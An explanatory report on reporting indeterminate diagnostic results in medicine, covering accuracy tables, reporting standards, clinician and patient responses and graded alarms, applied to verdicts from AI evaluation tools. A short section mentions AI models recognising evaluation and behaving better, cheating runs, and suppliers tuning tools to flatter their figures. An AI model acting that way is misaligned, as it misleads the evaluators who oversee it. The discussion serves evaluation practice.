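"Indeterminate" has a much narrower meaning here than in STARD, where it covers any result that is neither positive nor negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) treats indeterminate results as a special case of "intermediate" ones, and Shinkins and colleagues found that published studies often use the two terms interchangeably. A result called "indeterminate" in a medical paper may therefore still be informative.

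Shinkins and colleagues think the more important distinction is whether the result is valid. An invalid inconclusive result is missing or uninterpretable. A valid one comes from a test that worked but gave an answer between positive and negative. For example, one blood test for heart failure measures a hormone called BNP. In one study, a level below 167 ng/L meant no heart failure, a level above 462 meant heart failure, and anything in between was inconclusive. Repeating the test on a patient with a level of 300 should give roughly 300 again, so the doctor needs a different test. If the result is invalid because a urine sample was contaminated by accident, a fresh sample will often give a clear answer.

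Invalid results can still be informative if the disease helped to cause them. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of ultrasound images of the aortic valve, in which the amount of calcium on the valve was related to whether the image was readable. Discarding the unreadable images would have removed a particular kind of patient from the study.

Simel and colleagues proposed putting all inconclusive results in a single row of the results table. Shinkins and colleagues would put only the valid ones there and report the invalid ones separately, with their causes. Separating the two is more useful to someone who has to act on the figures, because a hospital might reduce contaminated samples by training staff, but training won't narrow the range of values in which a blood test is inconclusive.

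In *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) described a study of four imaging tests for glaucoma in 943 patients. They treated "borderline" as an ordinary result, separate from indeterminate ones. Depending on the test, they classed 4% to 8% of images as indeterminate and sorted these by cause: a low-quality result, no automatic classification, a fault in the image, or a patient who could not do the test.

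Unverifiable verdicts on AI systems can be divided in much the same way. A broken scoring program makes the result invalid, while a model whose true rate lies exactly on the tolerance limit gives a valid but inconclusive result. A result from too small a sample doesn't fit neatly into either class, because it is valid, but a larger test might well settle the question.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers try a test on 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, with these invented results:

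| Test result | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 20 | 20 |
| Negative | 10 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity and specificity were designed for tests with two results, so the researchers have to decide what to do with the middle row. If they drop it, 80 ill patients remain, of whom 70 tested positive, and the sensitivity is 70/80, or 87.5%. The specificity is 76/80, or 95%. If they count every indeterminate result as an error, the sensitivity falls to 70/100 and the specificity to 76/100. This second method is known as "intention to diagnose" because it keeps every patient whom the doctors set out to diagnose. There are other options too:

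| Treatment of the indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 87.5% | 95% |
| Counted as errors (intention to diagnose) | 70% | 76% |
| Counted as correct | 90% | 96% |
| Counted as positive | 90% | 76% |
| Counted as negative | 70% | 96% |

All five rows describe the same 200 patients. Dropping the indeterminate results shows how often the test is right when it gives an answer. Intention to diagnose is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the test, because it shows how often someone who takes the test gets the right answer. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend using intention to diagnose together with the three-row table to avoid overstating accuracy.

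However, intention to diagnose can mislead a patient who already has a clear result. Of the 74 people who tested positive, 70 (95%) were ill. The method counts the 20 healthy people with indeterminate results as false positives, even though none of them tested positive, and this lowers the figure to 70 out of 94, or 74%.

The three-row table avoids this problem because readers can calculate whichever figure they need. It also shows how much evidence an indeterminate result provides. Here, 20% of each group had one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an indeterminate result is not evidence for or against illness. If 30 of the ill patients and 10 of the healthy ones had received indeterminate results, the ratio would be 3, and a doctor would have some reason to suspect illness.

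A real example from Shinkins and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, the valid results were as follows:

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

When the inconclusive scans are excluded, the scan has a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity that rounds to 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. But 15% of patients had an inconclusive scan. If the scan replaced the flexible-camera examination of the bladder that patients usually have first, those patients would still need a further examination with a rigid camera. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count them as positive for this use, which lowers the specificity to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%.

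Of the 111 patients with inconclusive scans, 10 (9%) had cancer, compared with 20% of all the patients. An inconclusive scan was therefore evidence against cancer, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Inconclusive results were still treated like positive ones because of the harm of missing a cancer, and it makes sense to examine these patients again because a 9% chance of cancer is too high to ignore.

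### How much the handling rule changes published results

Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a doctoral thesis based on a 2012 paper with two colleagues, measured the effect on a widely studied test. The test, coronary CT angiography, uses a CT scan to look for narrowed heart arteries. The researchers found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients, but only 26 studies, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate the results both ways:

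| Pooled result | Unreadable scans left out | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive scan | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative scan | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The share of diseased patients the test missed rose from about 2% to about 7%. Schütz concludes that including the unreadable scans gives a more realistic picture of the test's clinical potential. At least one later meta-analysis of the same scan, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography in patients with stable chest pain* (2019), used intention to diagnose as a worst case.

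Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that counting unreadable scans as errors is too harsh. They treat an unreadable scan as missing data and ask what it would have shown if it had been readable. Statisticians call the data "missing at random" if, among patients with the disease and separately among those without it, unreadable scans would have been positive as often as readable ones. In that case, dropping the unreadable scans gives the right sensitivity and specificity, and counting them as errors makes both too low.

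Simulations of 5,000 meta-analyses for each of several scenarios compared two ways of handling missing results. When a tenth of the results were missing in both groups, intention to diagnose, which counts them as errors, underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%. Dropping them put both within 0.3% of the truth. In 26 real studies, specificity was 87.4% with the unreadable scans left out and 76.2% with them counted as errors.

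The objection is sound if the question is how well doctors can interpret a readable scan. But calcium deposits often make these scans unreadable, and a doctor forced to interpret one would probably make more mistakes than usual, so the data may not be missing at random. Stahlmann and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from the data alone why results are missing. And if a hospital wants to know how often scanning its patients will produce a correct result, an unreadable scan counts as a failure.

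Ma and colleagues' argument is also much weaker for valid inconclusive results, because a BNP level of 300 is a measured value, not missing data. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that dropping such results can remove patients whose disease is only partly developed. The remaining patients are either clearly ill or clearly healthy, so the test looks better than it would in ordinary use.

Some studies still have many indeterminate results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography in Ruling Out Significant Coronary Artery Disease in Candidates for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (2025), doctors could not evaluate 78 of 285 blood vessels. Including those vessels cut the test's overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and its positive predictive value from 56% to 27%, but the negative predictive value stayed at 95%. This suggests the researchers counted the unreadable vessels as positive.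 Under intention to diagnose, any diseased vessels among them would have counted as false negatives and lowered the negative predictive value.

### Do researchers follow the rules?

Most published studies do not report indeterminate results properly. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies reported inconclusive and missing results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across the reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers interpreted the requirement differently.

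Encouragement from a journal does not seem to have helped much. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies?*, checked 114 studies from before and after the change:

| Share of studies that reported: | 2015 (42 studies) | 2019 (72 studies) |
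|---|---|---|
| Result categories or cut-offs of the test (item 12a) | 45% | 49% |
| Handling of indeterminate results (item 15) | 17% | 6% |
| Handling of missing data (item 16) | 29% | 25% |
| A diagram of how patients moved through the study (item 19) | 21% | 50% |
| A table of test results against the reference standard (item 23) | 10% | 19% |

Reporting improved slightly, from an average of 15.1 of 29 items to 16.3, but reporting of indeterminate results did not improve. Its apparent fall from 17% to 6% is based on only seven studies in 2015 and four in 2019, so it could be due to chance.

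These figures may also be somewhat too pessimistic. Stahl and colleagues excluded item 11, on the reasons for choosing a reference standard, because they could not tell whether authors had omitted the reasons or had no alternative. Item 15 has a similar problem, since authors who had no indeterminate results may not have thought to say so. Requiring them to write "none" in that case would remove the ambiguity.

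Even experts find it hard to tell whether a study has met the requirement. In *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist* (2006), Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues had pairs of clinical epidemiologists assess 32 studies against the 2003 checklist and settle their differences, then repeat the exercise almost two years later. That version of the checklist had a single item for indeterminate results, missing data and outliers. The pairs judged that 20 studies met it the first time and 21 the second, but they changed their minds about roughly a third of the studies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25.

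Smidt and colleagues blame the articles more than the raters for the disagreement. Raters often contradicted their own earlier judgements, which would not happen if they had only interpreted the item differently from each other. Many articles left out patients without giving a reason, so it was unclear whether those patients had ever belonged to the study. Smidt and colleagues recommend a diagram that accounts for every patient, and the 2015 checklist made such a diagram a standard item.

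### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI evaluators could easily adopt the medical practice of publishing how many results were inconclusive, why they were inconclusive, and the rule for handling them. METR came close to this when it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of handling the cheating runs.

The three-row table would suit a tool that issues match, drift and unverifiable verdicts. To fill it in, the tool's supplier could alter 100 models, leave another 100 unchanged, and run the tool on all of them. If the results matched the worked example, the supplier could advertise a specificity of 95% by leaving out the unverifiable verdicts. A bank that bought the tool would then be surprised to get an unverifiable verdict on one model in five.

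The rule for handling unverifiable verdicts also affects how suppliers design their tools. If these verdicts don't count, a supplier can improve its figures by having the tool return one whenever a case is difficult. If they count as errors, it can do so by having the tool guess instead. Flipping a coin for each of the 40 indeterminate cases in the example would raise the expected sensitivity from 70% to 80% and the specificity from 76% to 86%, even though the tool would have no more information about those cases. The share of drift verdicts that are correct would fall from 95% to about 85%. Publishing the whole table lets readers see both practices.

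Other parts of the medical approach don't carry over, because AI evaluations often lack a reference standard, above all for whether a model is safe. *Clinical Applications of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Radiology* (2025) treated STARD's items on indeterminate and missing results as inapplicable because most of the studies it reviewed also lacked a reference standard. Without one, AI evaluators can still count and explain inconclusive runs, but they can't tell whether dangerous models produce such runs more often than safe ones.

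Unlike a patient's body during a blood test, an AI model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better as a result. The result then looks like an ordinary negative, and it will not be reported as indeterminate unless the evaluator checks for evaluation awareness and has decided beforehand how much awareness makes a result invalid. Developers can also cause inconclusive results by restricting access, and a developer with something to hide has more reason to do so. It is therefore risky to assume that missing results in AI evaluation are missing at random.

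STARD covers studies of tests, not the result slip that a clinician reads about one patient. An AI evaluation report often has to serve as both, showing how well the test works and giving a verdict on a particular model. If the report gave a rate of 20%, the bank would know how often the tool reaches no verdict, but not what to do when its own model is one of those cases.

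## How do clinicians and patients act on indeterminate results?

Doctors and patients often have to act on a single indeterminate result, and researchers have studied what they do. Readers of such a result can err by treating it as positive, treating it as negative, ignoring it, or responding with unnecessary tests.

Whether a response to an indeterminate result is wrong depends on how much evidence the result provides. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of disease unchanged, so a doctor who was right to wait before the test should still wait. A result with a different ratio should change the doctor's estimate somewhat, as with the inconclusive bladder scans that were evidence against cancer. Most studies recorded what people did but not what they believed, so a decision to operate or order another scan doesn't show that the doctor misread the result. The doctor may have had other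 good reasons for it.

### Treating the result as positive

Genetic tests often find a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), a difference in a person's DNA whose effect on the gene is unknown. Harmful mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 raise the risk of breast cancer. Women who carry one and already have cancer in one breast may benefit from having both breasts removed. The operation gives most other women no survival advantage. Guidelines advise doctors not to base treatment on a VUS.

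Many surgeons treat an uncertain genetic result as if it were a harmful one. Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed 377 surgeons who treated breast cancer patients in Georgia and Los Angeles County. Half of those who had seen 20 or fewer new patients in the past year said they managed a patient with a BRCA variant of uncertain significance the same way as one with a harmful mutation, compared with 24% of those who had seen more than 50. The survey doesn't show whether these surgeons misunderstood the result or understood it and chose to be cautious.

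Kurian and colleagues also surveyed patients, 666 of whom had taken a genetic test. They estimated how often a typical patient (white, over 50 and privately insured) had both breasts removed:

| Genetic test result | Patients at higher risk of carrying a mutation | Patients at average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mutation | 80% | 85% |
| VUS | 43% | 51% |
| No mutation | 34% | 42% |

The paper's abstract highlights that 51% of average-risk patients with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) had the operation. But 42% of those with no mutation also had it, so the VUS may explain only about nine percentage points. This difference is uncertain because only about 60 patients reported a VUS. About three in ten of all the patients were tested after surgery, when it was usually too late for the result to affect the choice.

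*Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results* (Nunez, Govind and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger relative difference among 326 patients at one Florida hospital, all of whom could have chosen to have only the tumour removed. Of the 91 patients with a VUS, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of the 235 (15%) with a negative result. After adjustment for age, cancer stage and other factors, patients with a VUS had roughly twice the odds of having the operation (95% interval 1.1 to 4.4 times). The abstract gives the two groups' rates as 39.7% and 24.8%, but those figures are the shares of patients with a VUS among those who had both breasts removed and those who had only the tumour removed, respectively.

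Studies disagree about whether a VUS affects surgery. Nunez and colleagues acknowledge that earlier population studies mostly found no effect. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients*, published in May 2026, cites two studies that linked a VUS to more frequent removal of the healthy breast, and a regional study by Abdel-Razeq and colleagues that found no meaningful effect on surgical decisions. The paper calls the influence of a VUS "highly context-dependent" and suggests that it may vary with counselling, access to genetic experts and how patients perceive uncertainty. The surgeons' own answers are therefore better evidence of misreading than the surgery rates.

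Doctors can also treat a borderline laboratory value as positive. Procalcitonin is a substance whose level in the blood rises during bacterial infections. Christensen, Haug and colleagues (2020), in *Hospital physicians’ experiences with procalcitonin*, interviewed 14 doctors at a Norwegian hospital that had introduced the test about 18 months earlier. The doctors found very high and low values helpful. When they were unsure what an intermediate value meant, they usually gave antibiotics "just in case".

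The way the hospital reported the results may have contributed to this. In internal meetings, its antibiotics team had presented rules that covered every value. For certain lung infections, the rules advised doctors to continue antibiotics at 0.25 μg/L or more and discouraged this at lower values. But the laboratory printed only a cut-off of 0.1 next to each result. A doctor who received a value of 0.2 would have seen there that it was above the cut-off, but not that the rules discouraged continuing antibiotics. Fourteen interviews can't show how often this happened, and the researchers chose doctors who ordered the test more than most of their colleagues.

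Lay readers sometimes treat a result as positive even though they correctly remember that it was uninformative. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). They recalled that the result was not informative, but 77% of them interpreted it as a harmful variant, and half of these had preventive surgery within a year. By contrast, in a survey from the same review, 10 patients with a VUS perceived about the same risk of breast cancer as 37 patients with no variant. Both samples are too small to show how common the error is, but the first shows that people can recall a result accurately and still misinterpret it. Asking a client to repeat an evaluation verdict may therefore not reveal a misunderstanding.

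Home HIV tests provide better numbers. The device shows a control line if the test worked and a test line if it detected signs of HIV. If there is no control line, the result is invalid, even if a test line appears. Galli, Maraj and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective multi-site study to evaluate the performance and usability*, showed 465 people in Canada a set of ready-made devices, including two kinds of invalid result:

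| How people read the device | Test line but no control line | No lines at all |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid (correct) | 59% | 96% |
| Positive | 25% | 0% |
| Negative | 11% | 1% |
| Did not know | 5% | 2% |

Both devices show a failed test, but one looks like a positive result, and a quarter of people read it as positive. Galli and colleagues note that this kind of failure would be rare in real use and would usually come from a manufacturing fault. The 59% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users misread failed tests, but it's good evidence that a sign of bad news can distract people from a sign that the test didn't work.

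Doctors and patients both seem more likely to make this error when part of the result resembles a positive. Doctors also seem to be influenced by the harm from missing a disease and the lack of a clear next step.

### Treating the result as negative

The people in the Canadian study also tested themselves, and trained observers read each device independently. The observers judged 22 of these devices invalid. Participants read 17 of them as invalid and the other five as negative. The observers were not a perfect standard, since they called seven devices positive when the laboratory confirmed only one infection. But if they were right about the five, participants mistook nearly a quarter of the failed tests for negative results. This is dangerous because someone who believes a test was negative has no reason to repeat it.

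People in Singapore made this mistake less often. Ng, Chow and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and User-Acceptability of HIV Self-Testing*, showed 994 people one positive, one negative and one invalid device, and a guide picturing seven possible results. About 95% read the invalid device correctly, 2.9% read it as negative and 1.8% as positive. This is close to the 96% for the blank device in Canada, so the gap between 95% and 59% doesn't necessarily mean the readers or instructions in Singapore were better. The most common error was calling the negative device invalid, which 6.1% did. Offering a third category can therefore make readers doubt a clear result.

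Some patients misread a variant of uncertain significance as good news. In a study of 30 breast and ovarian cancer patients, also described in *Communication about genetic testing*, those who did so felt relief or elation. Patients with the same kind of result can therefore make opposite errors, and warning against only one could push some readers towards the other.

*Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* examined how doctors interpreted laboratory results in routine practice. When doctors thought disease was unlikely, or had ordered the test to reassure the patient, they tended to interpret abnormal values as normal and do nothing more.

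The paper points out that doing nothing about an indeterminate result may often be correct. If a patient has a 1% chance of a disease, an abnormal value with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it only to about 3%. A doctor who does nothing can be right, but if the doctor records the value as normal, a colleague who sees the patient later with new symptoms will lose a piece of evidence. Evidence could be lost in the same way if a bank's engineer expected a model to be unchanged and filed an unverifiable verdict as a match.

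### Ignoring the result

Clinicians who have already decided how to treat a patient may ignore a test result. For *Guidelines vs mindlines*, Stewart, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 intensive-care consultants and four microbiologists at 10 English hospitals. All had used a rapid test for bacteria in patients with suspected pneumonia. They valued the test's speed, but one said "I would always treat the patient and not the result", and several said they would give a very sick patient antibiotics whatever the result.

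These clinicians were talking about clear negative results, which they had some reason to distrust because a test can miss an infection. An indeterminate result would probably influence them even less. The Norwegian doctors reasoned similarly. One would dismiss a positive procalcitonin result when convinced that the patient had no infection.

Ignoring an indeterminate result is sensible if its likelihood ratio is 1 and the doctor has plenty of other evidence. But the doctor may also forget that the test left a question unanswered. That is less dangerous in intensive care, because staff keep watching the patient and later receive laboratory cultures. A bank that ignored an unverifiable verdict might have no other check on its model.

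### Ordering further tests

An uninformative result can also make people want a more invasive test. I.M. Matters' *Emphasize potential prostate biopsy and cancer treatment outcomes* (2013) describes an experiment on the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. Researchers randomly assigned 727 men aged 40 to 75 to one of four imaginary situations and asked whether they would have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue from the prostate with needles:

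| Imagined PSA result | Would have a biopsy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 13% |
| No PSA test | 25% |
| Inconclusive | 40% |
| Elevated | 62% |

Sunita Sah, one of the researchers, explains in Health Imaging's *What can radiology do to curb investigation momentum?* that the inconclusive result gave no information about the likelihood of cancer. Men who received it should therefore have wanted a biopsy about as often as men who had no PSA test. Sah calls the extra demand for biopsies "investigation momentum" and attributes it mainly to a dislike of ambiguity and a growing commitment to resolving the uncertainty.

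The experiment would have been more convincing if all four groups had read the same material. The men with no PSA test read only about biopsies, while the other three groups also read about PSA tests, which might have made some of them more worried about cancer. But the extra material alone probably doesn't explain the 15-point difference, because the men with a normal result also read it and were the least interested in a biopsy.

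The men in the experiment were also only imagining their results. I.M. Matters reports that in a separate study of men aged 65 and over in the US veterans' health system, only 33% of those with a high PSA level had a biopsy within five years. In the experiment, 62% said they would. The veterans were older and more likely to have other illnesses, but the contrast suggests that the 40% figure may overstate how many men would have a biopsy after a real inconclusive result. The experiment also tested lay men, so it does not show that doctors' estimates of risk would shift in the same way.

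Doctors' records show that they follow up on indeterminate results. A lung scan for a suspected blood clot can be graded as normal or as showing a low, intermediate or high probability of a clot. *Referral Patterns and Diagnostic Yield of Lung Scintigraphy* examined 1,008 such scans, of which 158 (16%) were intermediate. Fewer than 1% of patients with a normal scan had a CT scan of the lung arteries within the next two weeks, compared with 21.5% of those with an intermediate scan. Intermediate results led to about half of the 68 follow-up CT scans.

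A possible clot in the lung is dangerous and a second test is a reasonable way to look for it, so ordering one is not evidence of misreading. Nearly 80% of patients with an intermediate scan had no CT in those two weeks, which may be more surprising, although their doctors may have used other tests or relied on symptoms. Doctors did distinguish between the two grades, since patients with a low-probability scan had a CT significantly less often than those with an intermediate one.

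A high rate of follow-up can be misleading without a comparison group. *Diagnostic Yield and Clinical Actionability of Genetic Testing in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a review from October 2026, cites a study in which doctors changed the care of 86% of patients with variants of possible significance. They also changed the care of 67.3% of patients with benign variants, so much of the follow-up in the first group may have happened anyway. In another study in the review, uncertain findings led to action in 34% of cases and harmful findings in 54%. To measure needless follow-up, researchers need to know what would have happened after a negative result or without a test.

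### What has been tried as a remedy?

Genetic counselling, in which a specialist explains the result in person, may help patients avoid excessive surgery. *Occurrence of variants of unknown clinical significance in genetic testing* cites research in which counselled patients did not have excessive surgery after a VUS, though they found it less reassuring than a negative result. Patients who receive counselling may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that counselling prevents surgery. Many patients also don't receive it. In the survey by Kurian and colleagues, 57% of higher-risk patients and 42% of average-risk patients had discussed their results only with a genetic counsellor, and few of the others had seen one.

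*The Development and Evaluation of Novel Patient Educational Material* (Cragun, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes written materials that tell patients a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) should not change their medical care, but that they should still share their family history of cancer with relatives. The advice about sharing matters because "do nothing" would be bad advice for a patient whose family history is itself a reason for concern.

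A stated next step may help doctors if somebody makes sure they use it. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of a hospital that had introduced procalcitonin testing without an active programme to guide its use. Patients there who had the test received antibiotics for longer. In other studies, where the test was part of such a programme, patients who had it received antibiotics for fewer days. This is the best evidence here that guidance can change what doctors do, but the programmes involved more than the wording of results, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The English intensive-care clinicians also had an optional set of prescribing rules, and one admitted that they often relied on instinct instead.

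A test report could give doctors probabilities instead of a vague label. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, compared a text summary of a test's accuracy with three kinds of diagram in a randomised trial. They noted that there was little evidence on how best to present such information or whether it affected care. Doctors may also need a lot of training to use such information. In *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*, emergency clinicians attended a 45-minute session, read the study protocol and watched a 23-minute video before using a graded test for sepsis. Together, these covered the likelihood ratio of each grade. A bank manager who receives an evaluation report is unlikely to spend that long learning to interpret it.

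Changing the label is simpler but can remove information. *Impact of COVID-19 on Ventilation-Perfusion (V/Q) Scans* describes a scheme that labels lung scans of "low or intermediate probability" as "non-diagnostic". The new term makes it harder to mistake a low-probability scan for a normal one. But if the hospital with 1,008 scans had merged its two grades this way, 56% of its patients would have received the same label, even though its doctors followed up on the two grades at different rates.

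Some professionals would rather not report uncertain results. *Tension between the need for certainty and numerous uncertainties* describes German focus groups on genetic screening of newborns, in which health professionals argued against reporting a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) because it could distress parents and mislead even medical experts. One mother wanted to hear about an earlier VUS if its meaning later became known. Withholding makes some sense in screening, where most babies are healthy and parents have not asked about a particular disease. It suits AI evaluation much less because customers can't tell what a missing result means, as with the models absent from METR's time-horizon page.

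For home tests, Galli and colleagues recommend that instructions stress that a missing control line makes the result invalid, whether or not a test line appears. They did not test this change. An AI report could similarly put "unverifiable" before any measured rate, so that readers learn the test failed before they see a number they might mistake for a valid result.

### Do these findings apply to engineers, executives and regulators?

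There is little direct evidence on how people who act on AI evaluations interpret an unverifiable verdict. Of the medical findings, those about presentation probably apply best to AI evaluations. People in Canada read two equally invalid devices very differently because of one line, and that mistake doesn't seem specific to medicine. An engineer could similarly see a 98% refusal rate in a report and overlook a note that the scorer was broken.

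How often each error occurs in medicine is less likely to carry over to AI evaluation, because the incentives differ. A doctor who misses an infection may lose a patient, so doctors have reason to treat a doubtful result as positive. An executive loses money by delaying a launch, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a bad model, so executives may be more inclined to treat a doubtful result as a pass.

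Engineers can repeat an inconclusive test more freely than doctors can, because a needless biopsy can injure a patient, while sending a model another 10,000 requests mostly takes time and money. This applies when the sample was too small, but not when the model recognised the test. A regulator may have less freedom than doctors or engineers, because a law that allows only approval or refusal forces an official to treat an unverifiable verdict as one or the other.

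Technical training may reduce misreading, but it can't be relied on to prevent it. About a quarter of surgeons who saw many breast cancer patients treated a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) like a harmful mutation, half the rate among their less experienced colleagues. Many executives will have less experience with evaluation reports than those surgeons had with genetic tests.

Researchers could adapt the PSA experiment to test how people act on these verdicts. They would give engineers, executives and regulators the same background on a model, randomly assign them to see a match, drift or unverifiable verdict or no test result, and ask whether they would deploy the model. If people who saw an "unverifiable" verdict caused by a broken scorer were more willing to deploy than people who saw no test result, the verdict would have reassured them even though it gave them no information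 about the model.

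## Do graded warnings lead to better decisions than binary ones?

Compliance with a warning tool means acting when it gives a warning, and reliance means not acting when it gives none. The bank complies with its checking tool if it investigates after a drift verdict, and relies on the tool if it carries on as usual after a match. Complying with a false alarm is a commission error, and relying on a tool that has missed a problem is an omission error.

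Most warning tools are binary, meaning they either raise an alarm or stay silent. Designers usually set them to go off at weak signs of danger because they prefer false alarms to missed dangers. If danger is rare, most alarms are then false, as most of the checking tool's drift verdicts were when only 2% of models had drifted.

People who get many false alarms tend either to ignore alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, or to check every one themselves if they can. Ignoring alarms is dangerous, and checking them all takes time away from other work. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey) cites an experiment in which only 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were real, compared with 90% when nine in ten were real.

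False alarms can also affect reliance, meaning how far people trust a system when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found that reliance depended partly on how often the alarms were right, although this was irrelevant to whether silence was safe. Compliance with the alarms did not depend on how often silence was right. If the bank's tool reports drift too often, staff may therefore come to doubt its match verdicts too.

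### Likelihood alarms

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display as an alternative to binary alarms. It has more than two levels, each standing for a different probability of danger. Participants did a tracking task while watching a set of four numbers for signs of a signal, and the display helped them divide their attention between the two. The experiment had only four participants, and the graded alarm did better than a binary one only when the workload was high.

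Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger experiment in 2014, described in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Sixty people operated a simulated chemical plant, where working out how much of each chemical to order and controlling the quality of the finished product were equally important. For quality control, an alarm system tested a container every eight seconds, and participants decided whether to repair it. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault.

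Half the participants had a binary alarm with a green and a red light. The others had a three-level alarm that flagged the same number of containers but divided them into red alarms and amber warnings, with amber meaning "possibly" faulty. In each group, half could click a button to see raw data that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

| | Binary alarm | Three-level: red alarm | Three-level: amber warning |
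|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were real | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Repaired, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Repaired unchecked, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

When participants could not check the raw data, those with the three-level alarm made significantly fewer wrong decisions about containers than those with the binary alarm. They ignored more alerts overall, but most of the alerts they ignored were false. When participants could check, both groups made similarly few mistakes, because the raw data showed the right answer in every case. The three-level group also got more orders right in both conditions, probably because it spent less time on the alerts.

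In the earlier study, checking took only a click and removed all doubt, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more demanding and found no benefit of graded alarms over binary ones. The bank's situation is closer to the one in this later study, because confirming a drift verdict may require thousands of new requests.

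### Do more levels help?

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run the same simulated plant with two, three or four alarm levels and no way to check the alarms. The four-level system split warnings into an upper level, where half were real, and a lower level, where 18% were.

Students with the binary alarm responded to 38 of its 68 alerts. Those with three levels responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with four levels responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 upper warnings and one of the 34 lower ones. Each added level reduced the number of wrong decisions because students made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults, usually the more serious error for a safety tool, did not fall significantly.

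The students with four levels treated the lower warnings much like a green light, so they may have reduced the four levels to two. If so, a binary alarm that went off less readily would have helped them just as much. Zirk and colleagues tested this with 60 students, excluding one from the analysis because of missing data. They compared the same three systems with a stricter binary alarm, which went off only for containers that the four-level system would have marked as red or upper warnings.

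Users of the stricter binary alarm missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from intact ones. Users of the four-level alarm were significantly better at this than users of the ordinary binary alarm, but users of the three-level alarm were not.

The settings of the experiment explain much of this result. These are the approximate numbers of containers at each level of the four-level system, out of 100:

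| Level | Faulty | Intact |
|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 14 | 2 |
| Upper warning | 9 | 9 |
| Lower warning | 6 | 28 |
| Green light | 1 | 31 |

Someone who wants to minimise losses should act when the probability of danger is above

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where *C*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of acting needlessly and *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of missing a real danger. Both errors cost 2 points here, so *p\** is 50%. The best strategies then give the following results:

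| Alarm system | Best strategy | Needless repairs | Missed faults | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | Repair nothing | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Three-level | Repair at red alarms | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Four-level | Repair at red alarms and upper warnings | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Stricter binary | Repair at every alarm | 11 | 7 | 18 |

A third level can prevent 12 errors, but a fourth prevents no more, and a binary alarm with a well-chosen threshold prevents just as many. The stricter binary alarm was also the easiest to use correctly. Every student who used it made the same number of each kind of error as the others, which suggests that they all followed it. Students with graded alarms had to work out for themselves which levels deserved a response.

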